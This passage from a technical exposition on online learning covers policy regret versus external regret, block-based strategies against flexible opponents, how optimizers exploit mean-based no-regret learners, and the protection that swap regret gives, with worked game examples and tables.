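Arora and colleagues left open whether any strategy could improve on the $n^{2/3}$ regret bound. Ofer Dekel, Jian Ding, Tomer Koren and Yuval Peres later proved that under bandit feedback no strategy can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors, even if the opponent reacts only by adding a fixed loss each time the player switches actions.

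### Flexible opponents

De Farias and Megiddo had earlier used growing blocks with a different assumption. Their player chooses among a list of strategies, which may be single actions or complete rules for playing the game. The blocks work as follows:

1. In block $k$, the player picks a strategy at random with probability $1/k$. Otherwise they pick the one with the best average payoff in the rounds when they used it.
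2. The player follows that strategy for one round more than the last time they chose it.
3. The player updates the strategy's average and starts the next block.

De Farias and Megiddo call an opponent flexible if each strategy on the list has a long-run average payoff that does not depend on what happened before the player adopted it. More precisely, the average over the next $s$ rounds must lie within $c/s^a$ of this long-run value in expectation, for some constants $c$ and $a>1/4$. Against such an opponent, the player's long-run average payoff is, with probability 1, at least that of the best strategy on the list. Unlike the theorem of Arora and colleagues, this result gives no rate.

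Tit-for-tat is flexible because its response depends only on the player's last action, but an opponent who cooperates until the player first defects and then defects forever is not flexible. Steady cooperation would earn 3 per round against this second opponent, but a player who defects even once can earn at most 1 in any later round.

De Farias and Megiddo also prove that, against any opponent, the player does at least as well in the long run as each strategy did in the rounds when the player used it. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that even a deterministic rule can achieve this guarantee for single actions, whereas Hannan consistency requires randomization. But even a player who loses every round of matching pennies satisfies the guarantee, because each action lost every time the player took it.

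The player can avoid this outcome by putting a better strategy on the list. If the list includes a strategy that secures the value of the game, as a regret-minimizing strategy does, the player secures it too, against any opponent. A player whose list contains "always cooperate", "always defect" and exponential weights therefore earns at least 3 per round against tit-for-tat in the long run, and never less than the 1 per round that defection secures. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (Farias and Megiddo, 2004) later developed a more general method of this kind and analysed several variants.

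### What the blocks cost

Blocks slow down learning against an opponent who does not react, because the player has fewer chances to change course and each mistake lasts for a whole block. With Exp3, the regret bound for blocks of length $\tau$ is $\sqrt{7\tau nN\ln N}$, which is $\sqrt\tau$ times the bound without blocks. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, blocks of ten raise the bound from about 312 to 985. If $\tau$ grows like $n^{1/3}$, the bound grows like $n^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt n$.

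Opponents who react to the player's actions can do far more damage. Suppose the player wins at matching pennies by matching the opponent's action, but the opponent always plays the opposite of the player's previous action. A player who switches actions every ten rounds loses at least nine of every ten. The better of the two fixed actions loses at most half the rounds against the same moves, so the player's external regret over $n$ rounds is at least $0.4n$.

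Policy regret does not reveal the problem, because a player who always named heads would also have lost nearly every round against this opponent. A fresh coin toss in every round would have lost only half. (Baños's intervals do not have this weakness, because the player still draws a new action each round.)

### Exploiting a player who has no regret

An opponent who knows that the player uses a no-regret rule can also plan around it. Researchers call this opponent the optimizer and the player the learner. The usual benchmark for the optimizer is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could earn in one round by announcing a mixed strategy to which the learner then plays a best reply, breaking ties in the optimizer's favor.

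*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner, if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The optimizer plays the same mixed strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a unique best reply. The learner must play this reply in almost every round, since any other action adds to their regret.

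Against many standard learning rules, the optimizer can do better by changing tactics during the game. Deng and colleagues study mean-based learners, who rarely take an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Exponential weights, Exp3 and Hannan's strategy with noise on the losses are all mean-based. In the following version of their example, each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's.

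| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer gains only when they play Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer announces Bottom with probability above 1/2, the learner prefers Middle to Right. If that probability is 1/2 or below, the optimizer's average payoff against Right is at most 0.

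In the repeated game, the optimizer can play Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. A learner who always takes the action with the highest total so far, as mean-based learners nearly do, responds like this:

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Optimizer's total | Learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 500 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −500 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | 9,000 | 0 |

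Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but it lost 5,000 in the first half and catches up only at the very end. The optimizer earns 0.9 per round instead of 0.

The learner's external regret is zero, because no single action would have earned more than 0 in total. Policy regret is also zero, because the optimizer fixed the whole plan in advance. But playing Middle instead of Right in the last 4,500 rounds would have earned the learner 4,500, so their swap regret is large. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* why a learner with no swap regret escapes the trap. Such a learner compares Right with Middle only over the rounds in which they played Right, so Middle's earlier losses do not count and the learner soon switches.

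### Protection from swap regret and its limits

Deng and colleagues prove that no optimizer can earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, then in each group that makes up a substantial share of the game, that action must be nearly a best reply to the frequencies of the optimizer's actions in that group. The optimizer's average payoff there can therefore be at most slightly above the Stackelberg value.

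Vanishing external regret is enough to give the same protection if the learner has only two actions, because swap regret then vanishes too. It is also enough in constant-sum games, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

According to Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, the no-regret rules that an optimizer cannot manipulate in two-player games are exactly those with no swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) had raised the question of whether having no swap regret was necessary to prevent manipulation.

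The protection can take a long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which the learner earns $\varepsilon$ by playing right when the optimizer plays Up, and nothing otherwise. The optimizer earns 1 only when they play Up and the learner plays left, so the Stackelberg value is 0. If the learner always plays left and the optimizer plays Up half the time, the learner's average regret is $\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the optimizer earns 0.5 per round while the learner's regret is only 0.005 per round.

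Games with private information or several stages need conditions stronger than low swap regret. A well-known example is a repeated auction with one seller and one buyer. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) cites an earlier result that the seller can extract the entire gains from trade from a mean-based buyer, which is more than the seller could extract from a strategic buyer. Learners with a limited budget must also decide whether to spend now or save for later, and *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) notes that such learners cannot guarantee vanishing average regret of any kind against arbitrary opponents.

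The 2025 paper on intractability proves that no efficient algorithm can find the optimizer's best plan in general games, but simple plans, like the one with two halves, can still earn more than the Stackelberg value. The optimizer also needs to know something about the learner's rule. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimizer who receives advice about that rule.

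Some of these results change when the optimizer faces several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimizer earns less than the Stackelberg value. The optimizer can still secure a modified value that allows for correlation between the learners' actions.

The learners' protection can fail as well. Collina and colleagues show that an optimizer may be able to manipulate a group of learners even if each has no swap regret. They construct strategies that prevent this without shared random numbers. Against these strategies, the optimizer gains nothing in the long run by departing from one fixed mixed strategy, and each learner keeps its swap regret low. But the learners must know one another's payoffs and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that no efficient strategies can do the same in general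 games unless Nash equilibria are easy to compute, which most computer scientists doubt.

### When external regret is a suitable measure

An advantage of external regret is that a player can keep it low without a model of the opponent. A player who wants low policy regret has to assume that the opponent forgets and that the blocks are long enough for this to happen. If either assumption is wrong, trying out actions may ruin the rest of the game, and holding an action for a block may lose nearly every round. A Hannan-consistent player secures the value of the game without these assumptions.

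The two measures also nearly agree when the player has little influence on the others. Suppose that always taking action $i$ would change the loss from that action by at most $\delta$ in any round, including all the opponents' reactions, and that this is true for every $i$. Then

$$P_n\;\le\;\overline R_n+\delta n,$$

where $\overline R_n$ is the pseudo-regret. A commuter among thousands of drivers is in this position, as is a small investor in a large market. If $\delta=0.001$, the reactions add at most 10 to policy regret over 10,000 rounds.

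Sometimes outsiders benefit when players fail to cooperate. Two sellers who could both profit from high prices are in a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers are better off if both defect by undercutting. Hartline describes a proposal for regulating pricing algorithms that treats a seller's behaviour as competitive if the seller's swap regret vanishes. A seller can meet this standard whatever the other seller does. A regulator can test for it using data on prices and sales if the seller's algorithm explores enough and its exploration probabilities are available.
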